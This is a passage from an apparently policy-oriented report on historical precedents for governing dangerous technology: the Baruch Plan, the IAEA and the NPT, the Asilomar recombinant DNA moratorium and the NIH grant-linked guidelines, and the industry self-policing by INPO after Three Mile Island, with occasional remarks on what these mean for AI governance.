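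The talks continued for almost three more years. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, describes how the Security Council sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947. The commission produced a second report that September and a third in May 1948, in which it admitted a stalemate. The General Assembly pressed for further discussions, which stopped in November 1949. By then the Soviet test in August had ended the American monopoly.

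The American government had still not dropped the plan in April 1950, when Acheson, by then Secretary of State, wrote to the US Atomic Energy Commission about it. Pike (1950), the commission's acting chairman, replied that its members had examined the UN recommendations again. In January 1952 the General Assembly dissolved the UN commission, which had never acquired a mine, a plant or an inspector, and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission.

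### Was a deal ever possible?

Some of the Americans behind the offer seem to have been more sincere than others. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that Lilienthal's group believed in its plan. Truman's commitment is harder to judge, and it had faded by mid-1946, when he became convinced that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. Baruch and his advisers seem to have preferred no agreement to a compromise, because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Zaidi and Dafoe also note the historian Shane Maddock's harsher view that Baruch's plan was an "obvious propaganda ploy". Oppenheimer thought the plan was a negotiating position that could never have been the basis for an agreement.

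There is little evidence that Stalin could have been persuaded. He committed fully to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely, though they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Stalin probably belongs in the last row of the illustrative table.

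The Soviet refusal may not mean that the government opposed international control. A Soviet leader who wanted it might still have rejected an offer that required him to go first. Summerscales writes that the Soviet government was cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal report before it rejected Baruch's version. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians know much less about Soviet policy than about American policy.

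If Stalin was determined to have a bomb, Baruch's changes could not have altered the outcome. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail. In March, Lilienthal's group had already put control of raw materials first, which was part of the order Wallace objected to. The veto clause was still a mistake. It gave Soviet diplomats a respectable reason to refuse, and Baruch had told the American public so often that it was essential that he could not easily drop it. Without it, the two sides would have turned sooner to the much more important question of whether Stalin would admit inspectors. Wu also criticises American officials for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to Soviet requirements.

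Remarkably, this radical plan became official policy. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a frightening technology can win wide support for radical proposals, but that the support may be tenuous. Some American officials backed international control because it was popular, or because they could blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. Byrnes backed it partly to keep atomic diplomacy inside the State Department. These officials had little reason to keep supporting it once it seemed to require sacrifices. Even Oppenheimer had given up by 1947, when he asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from the negotiations.

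Secrecy made the problem seem less urgent. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and a government that believed this had little reason to give up much to prevent an arms race. The Soviets actually needed four years. Groves based his estimate partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so few people knew enough to dispute it. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected a Soviet bomb much sooner, as did Szilard, but wartime secrecy rules had kept them from making their case. Officials were just as badly informed about the American stockpile. One war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs when only a handful existed.

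In Kingdon's terms, there was an urgent problem and, by March 1946, a detailed proposal. But a treaty also needs political will in more than one government at the same time. The American scientists could lobby senators about the domestic law but had no way to lobby Stalin.

### What came later and smaller

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would share some nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. His speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The Authority would have owned the world's uranium mines and dangerous plants, whereas the IAEA leaves them under national control and sends inspectors to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. This is close to the arrangement that Lilienthal's group had called hopeless.

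Governments accepted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) because it asked for much less than international ownership and offered something in return. Countries without nuclear technology could get help with reactors and training, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept their bombs. The Soviet government dismissed Atoms for Peace as propaganda but still joined the agency. The IAEA both promotes and inspects nuclear energy. A similar combination damaged the US Atomic Energy Commission, but promotion was a large part of why governments joined the IAEA. However, Summerscales lists France, India and Pakistan among the countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance and later developed weapons.

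The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which took effect in 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to promise never to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, it recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and gave them some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb, which many governments probably valued more than having a bomb themselves. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council, could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

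The treaty dealt with the problem of who should act first mainly by placing the risk on countries without the bomb. They renounced it at the outset, while the nuclear powers have no deadline for disarming. The United States and the Soviet Union could both accept this because neither had to disarm before the other.

The IAEA, which some people now want to copy for AI, passes the four checks for a durable institution. It has its own statute, money from its members and a permanent staff, and it has done its job through many changes of government. Its weakest part is enforcement. The agency can report a violator to the Security Council, which may impose sanctions, as it did on Iran from 2006. But any permanent member can veto them, which Baruch wanted to prevent.

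The treaty has about 190 members and remains one of the most widely adhered-to security treaties despite years of deadlock (Bandarra, 2026, *No Consensus, Again*). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Members normally meet every five years to review progress, but they have not agreed on a final document since 2010. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without one. According to Elbahtimy (2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*), this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed.

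The immediate cause of the 2026 review conference's failure was a dispute over Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Today, 2026) cites diplomats who said the American delegation insisted that the text criticize Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the latest draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its IAEA-safeguarded nuclear sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for resisting serious talks about disarmament. The final draft failed even though it had already weakened much of the language on their obligations (Inter Press Service, 2026).

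None of this suspends the treaty, which the members extended indefinitely in 1995. The rejected text would mainly have reaffirmed existing commitments. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds that governments still strongly support the treaty in speeches but do too little to carry it out. The attacks on Iran may damage the treaty more than the failure to agree on a text, because governments admit inspectors expecting to be safer, and they have now seen two countries bomb nuclear sites that were under inspection.

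## Researchers pause their own work: recombinant DNA and the rules tied to grants

The atomic scientists could achieve little until Congress or a foreign government acted, but the molecular biologists of the 1970s could start by stopping their own experiments. Most of them also depended on the same few public agencies for money, which mattered at least as much as their good intentions.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined together from different organisms. Certain enzymes cut DNA at particular points, and one of them, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends that attach to any other DNA it has cut. A researcher can therefore join a toad gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. The plasmid serves as a vector, carrying the gene into a bacterium, which multiplies and soon produces billions of copies to study. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, or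 *E. coli*, which is easy to grow but has close relatives living in the human gut.

### From one experiment to a moratorium

In 1971, Paul Berg's group at Stanford was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Berg's student Janet Mertz mentioned the plan at a summer course on Long Island, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object because he feared that gut bacteria might spread the virus's genes among people. Berg also lectured in Sicily that summer, where about eighty people argued about the hazards over beer until midnight, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981 and took part in much of what followed, describes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) how Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment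 that autumn.

Herbert Boyer in San Francisco and Stanley Cohen at Stanford soon developed a much easier method. They used EcoRI to join two plasmids, each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the result into *E. coli*. Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal meeting in New Hampshire. Two alarmed researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for a discussion of the dangers. On the last morning, after about half an hour of discussion, those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. *Science* published their letter in September.

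The Academy chose Berg to lead the committee. He had recently learned that some of the scientists who were requesting plasmids wanted to do the very tumour-virus experiment he had given up. "I was really shocked," he told the reporter for Time's *Doomsday*. He and six others met for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. Their letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

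1. Giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or new combinations of resistance that did not exist in nature.
2. Joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself.

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", a letter published in 1974, asked scientists only to "carefully weigh" plans to put animal DNA into bacteria. It also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting early the next year. It acknowledged that its concerns were based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

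Eleven people signed the letter, partly because Cohen had complained. He had learned that no plasmid expert attended the meeting at MIT, feared the restrictions would fall mainly on his own field, and threatened to write a separate letter. Berg invited him to sign, and Boyer signed too, so the signatories included the people best placed to do the experiments.

Researchers everywhere observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in science, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Irving Johnson, a research executive at the drug company Eli Lilly, later wrote that his company had also stopped work. In France, a government research agency enforced the pause through its grant reviews. Szilard's attempt to stop physicists from publishing in 1939 had been much less successful. Berg's group asked for less, naming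 two types of experiment and promising a meeting within months at which the pause could end. It also had the Academy's support and belonged to a field small enough for the leaders to know one another.

### Asilomar ended the pause

The biologists' moratorium was already seven months old when they met at the Asilomar conference centre, on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975, though people often remember the meeting as the place where they imposed it. They were there to decide whether to end it and on what terms. Fredrickson counts about 90 American invitees and 60 from twelve other countries. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file nothing until the meeting was over.

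The scientists disagreed about the danger and even more about what to do. A working group on plasmids proposed an elaborate system for classifying experiments. The group on animal viruses thought the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for tumour viruses would be enough for most work, and only one member, Andrew Lewis, wanted to wait for safer vectors. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, called for ending the moratorium without the plasmid group's restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

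The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner argued forcefully for biological containment, the idea that broke the deadlock. Besides using locks and filters to keep bacteria inside a laboratory, researchers could breed bacteria and vectors too weak to survive outside it. Some participants stayed up that night designing a safer vector.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained what might happen if somebody fell ill. One discussed negligence and strict liability, and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up controlling the research. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers spent the night writing a statement. In the morning, Brenner proposed testing opinion on the words "the pause is over", and an overwhelming majority raised their hands. At noon, Berg called a vote on the whole statement. Four or five people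 opposed it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen.

The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work proceed with appropriate safeguards. It kept a short list of experiments on hold, including work with the DNA of highly dangerous microbes and with toxin genes. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe the outcome as a temporary extension of the moratorium, but that is true at most of the short list. Researchers could even resume work on animal viruses, which had first worried Berg, if they used weakened bacteria and a well-equipped laboratory.

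The day after the meeting, the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules. The government had set it up in October 1974, at the request of Berg's group. The proposal therefore had somewhere to go, an advantage Kingdon would recognise. Much of the content was also ready-made, since health agencies already classified dangerous microbes and laboratories had methods for handling them.

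### How the guidelines worked

The advisory committee spent more than a year turning the interim rules into guidelines. It circulated a draft in July 1975, which most critics said was too lax. In December, the members compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. Fredrickson held a public meeting in February 1976 and issued the guidelines on 23 June.

*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes a system of two barriers, so that one might hold if the other failed. Physical containment had four levels, P1 to P4, and biological containment for work with *E. coli* had three, EK1 to EK3.

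| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice in microbiology |
| P2 | Extra precautions, such as limiting sprays of fine droplets |
| P3 | Safety cabinets, and lower air pressure in the laboratory than in the rest of the building |
| P4 | An isolated laboratory with airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain, K-12, which rarely settles in the human gut |
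| EK2 | Weakened K-12 or vectors, with a survival rate outside the laboratory of at most one in 100 million |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals and other relevant environments |

Whatever precautions they took, researchers still could not use DNA from the most dangerous microbes, make bacteria that produced very powerful toxins, or deliberately release any organism containing recombinant DNA. They also needed special permission to grow more than ten litres of bacteria known to make a harmful product.

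Suppose a researcher wanted to find the rat gene for insulin. This was not a forbidden experiment, so the next question was where the DNA came from. A rat is a mammal but not a primate, and the rules for a mixture of DNA fragments from such an animal called for P3 and EK2. The requirements fell as the researcher learned more about the material:

| Experiment | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
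| Mixed fragments of rat DNA | P3 | EK2 |
| A harmless rat gene, purified to at least 99 per cent | P2, or P3 | EK2 with P2, or EK1 with P3 |
| Bacteria with one fully studied, harmless rat gene | P2 | EK1 |
| Mixed fragments of human DNA | P4, or P3 | EK2 with P4, or EK3 with P3 |

The researcher had to estimate the experiment's hazard in the grant application and certify that suitable facilities existed. A biohazard committee at the university checked the laboratory, and the NIH's scientific reviewers checked the estimate when they judged the application. If the reviewers and the researcher could not agree, the case went to the advisory committee or its office.

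A rough calculation shows why the rules limited quantity as well as type. If one in 100 million escaped bacteria survives, a spill of 1,000 would leave 0.00001 survivors on average, or one survivor in every 100,000 such spills. But ten litres of dense culture might contain 10¹³ bacteria, and if they all escaped, about 100,000 would survive. EK2 was clearly designed for small accidents, although the survivors of a large one would not necessarily spread or do harm.

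Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, carried out the rat insulin experiment and broke the rules. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Axel Ullrich used a vector that the advisory committee had provisionally approved in January 1977 but the NIH director had not yet certified. The laboratory learned of its mistake on 1 March. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and later repeated the work with a vector that the director certified in April. The laboratory's directors announced the work, the first cloning of a mammalian gene, at a press conference in May without mentioning the breach.

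The episode is evidence both for and against the system. A group in a fierce race threw away a historic result, which suggests the rules had force. But the public did not hear about the episode at the time, and Cook-Deegan considers the second vector less safe than the first.

### Grants as the lever, and the gap they left

The NIH made the guidelines a condition of its grants, although they were not law. It paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, and researchers knew they could lose their funding if they broke the guidelines. By January 1977, the National Science Foundation, NASA, the Department of Defense and the Energy Research and Development Administration had also applied the guidelines to researchers they funded.

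The NIH showed in 1981 that it would use grants to enforce the rules. The year before, Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, had tried without authorisation to treat two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, using recombinant DNA. An investigation found that he had violated both the guidelines and the rules protecting human subjects. Fredrickson imposed penalties that affected Cline's existing grants and limited his chances of winning new ones for three years. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, recounts the case in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir.

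A company that took no federal grants could not lose them for breaking the rules. Singer wrote that officials expected "voluntary compliance" from the private sector while they looked for ways to extend the rules. The difference between academics and these companies was greatest for work with human genes. An academic who wanted to find the insulin gene in mixed human DNA needed a P4 laboratory, and very few existed. No federal rule stopped a company without grants from trying the same experiment in an ordinary laboratory.

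Around 1980, however, Eli Lilly and the young biotechnology company Genentech voluntarily submitted their plans for large-scale production to the NIH advisory committee. They had reason to want official approval, since they would soon be asking regulators to license their products and the public to accept them. The committee normally met in public, so it had to decide whether to close its meetings when it discussed trade secrets. Fredrickson urged the members to accept this quasi-regulatory role until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was ready to take over.

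### Cambridge and Congress

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the middle of Cambridge, Massachusetts. In February 1976, it advertised a public meeting in the classified section of a local newspaper. The notice described a plan to "renovate" space for research on cells and viruses but did not mention recombinant DNA. Few people came. Some of Harvard's own biologists opposed the laboratory, and in June the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the dispute from a newspaper article.

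Vellucci held a hearing on the evening of 23 June, the same day the NIH released its guidelines. He asked why anyone would do recombinant DNA work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that this changed the subject from national research policy to local public health, where the city had broad legal powers. The council suspended all recombinant DNA work in Cambridge for three months and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor.

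The board met in public twice a week that autumn and heard from scientists on both sides. In January 1977, it recommended allowing the research under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's. The council adopted them unanimously in February and created a local biohazards committee with regular inspections. The Cambridge ordinance is an exception to the National Library of Medicine's statement that none of the proposed federal, state or local controls became law.

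The ordinance applied to companies as well as universities, so it closed part of the gap the NIH had left. In June 1982, a technician at the biotechnology firm Biogen poured five gallons of genetically altered *E. coli* down a sink in Cambridge. The company was then asking the city for permission to grow bacteria in quantities a hundred times larger than the local rules allowed. Biogen said the bacteria were harmless, but its president still took samples from the sewers.

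Scheffler finds that many of these companies came to prefer towns with rules, because a town that had already debated the work was safer to invest in than one that might suddenly ban it. Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry, and ninety communities in the Boston area had local rules by 2024. The rules were surely not the main attraction, since Harvard and MIT were nearby, but they evidently did not drive the industry away.

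Congress also came close to regulating the research. By March 1977, members had introduced two bills, and most people thought a federal law was inevitable. Members introduced fourteen more over the next few years, but none passed. Fredrickson estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half his time from 1976 to 1978.

In late 1978, at the urging of the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, he expanded the advisory committee to include more members from outside science. Walters sees this as part of an implicit new bargain, in which the committee remained the main overseer and Congress did not replace it. The bills probably did more good as threats than they would have as laws, because they pushed the NIH to open up its committee but left the agency free to change the rules.

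### The evidence comes in

At Asilomar, the scientists had said that protection should be strictest at the start and change as they learned more. They had little evidence at the time. Two British researchers presented experiments showing that E. coli K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for most participants to absorb the results.

There were also theoretical reasons to expect altered bacteria to die out. In its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), the NIH imagined a new organism that made up 90 per cent of a population but grew 10 per cent more slowly than its natural rival. After 207 generations, or a little over a week at one generation an hour, it would make up one part in a million. The argument fails if the foreign gene gives the bacterium an advantage, as antibiotic resistance can, which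 was one reason Berg's group had singled out resistance genes.

In 1977, specialists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that researchers were very unlikely to turn K-12 into a dangerous gut microbe by accident, but the NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. The guidelines called for a review at least once a year, but Walters points out that they contained no clear procedure for revision, so proposals to loosen them could look like attempts to break them. By early 1979, even Singer was complaining that the advisory committee had begun to resemble a "ponderous" regulator. Some of the organisers of Asilomar soon wanted to abolish it and make the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson kept the committee and loosened the rules further. By about 1982, local committees administered most of the rules that were left.

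The hazards that the scientists debated at Asilomar never appeared, and the restrictions made it harder to do the experiments that would have measured them. But nobody could have known in 1974 that the hazards would not appear, and the delay to research was modest, at most two or three years by Walters's estimate. Starting with strict rules and loosening them as evidence comes in seems a reasonable response to a danger nobody can yet estimate, provided that somebody is responsible for loosening them.

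### What is left

The advisory committee survived by taking on human gene therapy in the early 1980s. This therapy treats disease by putting DNA into patients' cells. A working group under Walters wrote guidance for researchers, and the committee reviewed proposed trials one by one in public. The FDA also reviewed trials, but in private. The first authorised trial of gene transfer took place in 1990.

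This duplication made the committee vulnerable. The NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) records a July 1996 proposal to terminate it. Scientists and others objected, and the committee continued. In 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, a relatively healthy volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, which led to calls for stricter oversight. The NIH ended the committee's reviews of gene therapy in 2019 and turned it into a general adviser on new biotechnologies. The FDA kept the power to stop a trial, so the main loss was public discussion of individual cases.

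The guidelines and the local committees have lasted longer. They meet the four checks reasonably well. Grant conditions give them a contractual basis, the NIH and the universities pay for the staff, institutions that break the rules can lose funding, and the system has survived every change of government since President Ford's. It has lasted even though it has no statute of its own. The NIH could revise it without asking Congress, which probably helped, because a law written in 1977 might have locked in rules based on that year's fears.

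The weakness of the recombinant DNA rules is that they apply to a technique, so a laboratory that studies a dangerous natural virus without using recombinant DNA falls outside them. In 2025, the NIH began a wider effort to modernise its biosafety oversight, and from June it required institutions to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees. President Trump had ordered a halt in May to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could make a microbe more harmful. Violators could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. He also told officials to develop a strategy for research without federal money, which Singer had identified as a gap in 1977.

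### Who was missing from the room

Admirers of Asilomar, including Walters, say that the scientists raised the alarm before anyone had been hurt and accepted limits on work they badly wanted to do. Critics reply that a group of researchers chose the questions and the guests, then gave itself permission to continue its work.

The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, though neither subject was obscure. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty banning such weapons, came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government, which had joined the treaty, was secretly expanding its weapons programme. Doctors and journalists were already arguing about "human genetic engineering"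 in 1973, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*. In the organisers' defence, they had three and a half days and barely reached agreement on laboratory safety. A debate about weapons or human heredity would almost certainly have left them with no rules. But the narrow agenda also made it easy to believe that containment was the only problem.

Berg's guest list, made up mostly of molecular biologists, is harder to defend. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that biologists could not regulate the field wisely alone and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, complained instead that the participants were "a bunch of innocents abroad", hardly any of whom had handled dangerous microbes.

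Anderson's complaint suggests that some outsiders would have demanded less caution, although critics often assume they would have demanded more. Specialists in infection were among the first to doubt that K-12 was dangerous. The residents of Cambridge looked into the matter for months and then allowed the research to go ahead with a few extra safeguards. A wider group might therefore have agreed on much the same rules, with less suspicion afterwards, or it might have agreed on nothing in the time available. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge board and was among Asilomar's best-known critics, admitted that a more open process risked losing control of the issues.

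About 300 people returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, many of them too young to remember the first meeting. WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) reports that the organisers sought a more varied group. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale thought it had been appropriate to bring the experts together in 1975, because so few people could do the work. He now believes that researchers should not decide such questions alone, and doubts that a similar meeting could succeed when the tools are cheap and available almost everywhere.

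The old form of containment is also less useful for some of the new proposals. Researchers want to release engineered microbes on purpose, for example to repair cracks in concrete, but the 1976 rules banned deliberate release. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the meeting, had recently joined a call for a moratorium on "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might escape normal immune defences. Like Berg's group, she and her colleagues want to stop before anyone has done the experiment, but they cannot count on one agency funding nearly everyone who might try it.

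## An accident leads to industry self-policing: Three Mile Island

Unlike the biologists, the companies that ran American nuclear power stations in the 1970s had no common funder that could enforce rules by threatening their grants. But they did share a reputation, which an accident at one plant put at risk in 1979.

### The accident

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe the valve had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water when it had too little, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

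The control room made the operators' job harder. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The instruments displayed temperature and pressure, but none showed directly that the water was turning into steam.

Officials outside the plant were nearly as confused. Two days into the accident, some officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, misread a burst of radiation and recommended an immediate evacuation. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. Over the weekend, others at the NRC wrongly feared that hydrogen inside the reactor was about to explode.

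The plant's buildings contained most of the radiation. One estimate predicted an average of 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the roughly two million people living within 50 miles, which means about a 50 per cent chance of no extra deaths. About 325,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, so such a small increase would be impossible to detect. The commission judged that the worst health effect was mental stress, which was severe but short-lived. Later studies of local residents have mostly found no clear rise in cancer from the radiation, although some epidemiologists think the official dose estimates were too low.

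The financial damage was much easier to see. The commission expected the accident to cost between one and two billion dollars even if the owner could repair the reactor, which never ran again.

### Twelve commissioners and a six-month deadline

President Carter appointed the commission two weeks after the accident. Most people call it the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The other eleven members included the governor of Arizona, the president of the steelworkers' union, the president of a conservation society, a professor of nuclear engineering, a sociologist and a resident of Middletown. The commission and its staff took more than 150 formal depositions in six months, and the commission delivered its report on 30 October.

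The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, concluded that "the fundamental problems are people-related problems and not equipment problems". The equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. But the commission thought it too simple to blame the operators, because their training had barely covered serious accidents and their written procedures were confusing. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, had warned that operators at another plant had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. The engineer urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it sent none.

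Regulators and companies had also studied the wrong accidents. The disputes over emergency cooling in the early 1970s were about the sudden break of a very large pipe, when machines must react before any person can. Small faults are far more common, and a small leak develops slowly enough for operators to fix it or make it worse.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island doubted that more rules would help much. Complying with the existing ones took so much effort that people had come to equate compliance with safety. The commission still wanted strict government standards, but it also advised the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" and to arrange independent evaluations of every plant. It took no position on whether the country should build more reactors.

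Much of the programme went ahead, but Carter and Congress did not accept the commission's design for a new regulator.

| What the commission recommended | What followed |
|---|---|
| The industry polices its own standards | The companies gave the job to a new institute |
| Better training for operators | The institute began to accredit training programmes, and the NRC later required such training |
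| Systematic sharing of experience between plants | The institute and the NRC each set up a programme |
| A single head for the NRC in place of five commissioners | Rejected; a reorganisation in 1980 gave the chairman more power |
| One federal agency in charge of emergency planning | The Federal Emergency Management Agency took over planning outside the plants |
| An end to the "low population zone", the small area around a plant on which emergency planning relied | The NRC required plans for ten miles around each plant but kept the zone in its rules on sites |

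### Why one accident threatened every company

The new institute was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In October, the commissioners described it as "recently created" and suggested that it might be suitable for the job. INPO later credited the commission with helping to influence the industry's decision to create it. The commission's investigation may well have done so, but its recommendation was published after the companies had already decided.

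Kingdon's point about ready proposals applies to private organizations too. The nuclear navy already had a tradition of strict inspections that civilians could copy, and INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*.

*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's study of nuclear safety after the accident, gives the standard explanation of why the companies moved so fast. A company could run its own plant perfectly and still lose it after a second accident elsewhere, because the public and the government would be unlikely to distinguish careful owners from careless ones. The country had 72 operating reactors in 1979. If an accident was equally likely at each, a company that owned two of them would face 97 per cent of the danger (70 out of 72) from reactors it did not control. Managing its own reactors better could do little about that danger, so it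 needed some way to improve the other companies.

Federal law also made reactor owners financially dependent on one another. If the damage from an accident exceeds the operator's own insurance, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute, up to a maximum that is now more than $150 million per reactor.

It also helped that most electricity companies in 1979 had a local monopoly. One company gained no customers when another disgraced itself, so they could exchange embarrassing information without helping a competitor. This matters for anyone who hopes that AI companies will police one another. Many American plants now compete to sell electricity, and INPO has kept its members, but it had twenty years to become established before they did.

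### Inspections, grades and insurance

INPO is a non-profit corporation whose board consists mostly of utility chief executives. By 2026 it had about 305 permanent employees and a budget of about $110 million, mainly from members' dues, according to the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which includes INPO's own account of its work. Companies also lend it staff for 18 to 24 months, and it expected them to provide about 650 more people for short assignments in 2025. Many of the people who inspect a plant therefore work at similar plants and take ideas back with them.

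A full review usually involves 18 to 25 specialists. They study the plant's data, watch people at work and test control-room crews on simulated emergencies. They compare what they find with standards that the industry helped write, which often go further than the law. The plant receives a list of weaknesses to correct and a grade from 1 (best) to 5. The team presents its results to the company's chief executive in person. A smaller team visits about two years after the review, and INPO monitors operating data in between.

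INPO keeps the grades from the public, but at its annual conference its president would show the assembled chief executives how each company's plants had scored. A bad grade therefore humiliated an executive in front of the people with the most reason to be angry about it.

If embarrassment fails, INPO's president can complain to the company's chief executive and then to its board. The last resort is to suspend the company's membership. INPO had never needed to do this by 2007, when its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* warned that suspension would limit a company's ability to get insurance. The insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual company owned by the utilities, and it reads INPO's evaluations. Outside accounts usually add that bad grades raise a plant's premiums, but INPO's own description mentions only problems that could affect whether a member is insurable.

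INPO's work on training is tied more directly to the law. The National Nuclear Accrediting Board reviews each company's training programmes every six years and can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. Five members sit on each case, and three of them must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The NRC made proper training a legal requirement in 1993 and accepts accreditation as a way of meeting it.

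The NRC's staff may also observe some of INPO's inspections if the company being inspected agrees. When INPO finds a violation that the law requires the company to report, it tells the company first, then makes sure the NRC learns of the violation if the company doesn't report it.

INPO passes the four checks for a durable institution. It has a corporate charter and binding commitments from its members, steady income from dues, leverage over those members, and a function that has survived every change of president since Carter. But others hold much of that leverage, since the insurer can refuse coverage and only the NRC can close a plant.

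### Better figures, uncertain credit

American plants improved enormously after 1979. INPO's 2007 report gives these figures:

| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity factor (output as a share of the maximum possible) | 63 per cent at a typical plant | Median above 91 per cent |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns | Six a year at a typical plant | None in the year at most plants |
| Workers' collective radiation dose | High | Lower by a factor of seven |
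| Industrial accident rate | High | Lower by a factor of seven |

INPO claims some of the credit, but every company joined, so there are no nonmembers to compare with the members. The NRC was also imposing new rules on the same plants in the same years.

Owners also had a strong commercial reason to improve. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs at 91 per cent of capacity instead of 63 per cent produces almost 2.5 million more megawatt-hours a year. At an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, the extra output is worth about $98 million, nearly as much as INPO now spends in a year on the whole industry. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the sale of almost half of the country's reactors to independent producers, along with the growth of larger owners, was associated with a 10 per cent rise in operating performance. But most of those sales took place around 2000,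 so competition cannot explain the earlier gains, which had already brought the average capacity factor to about 77 per cent by 1995.

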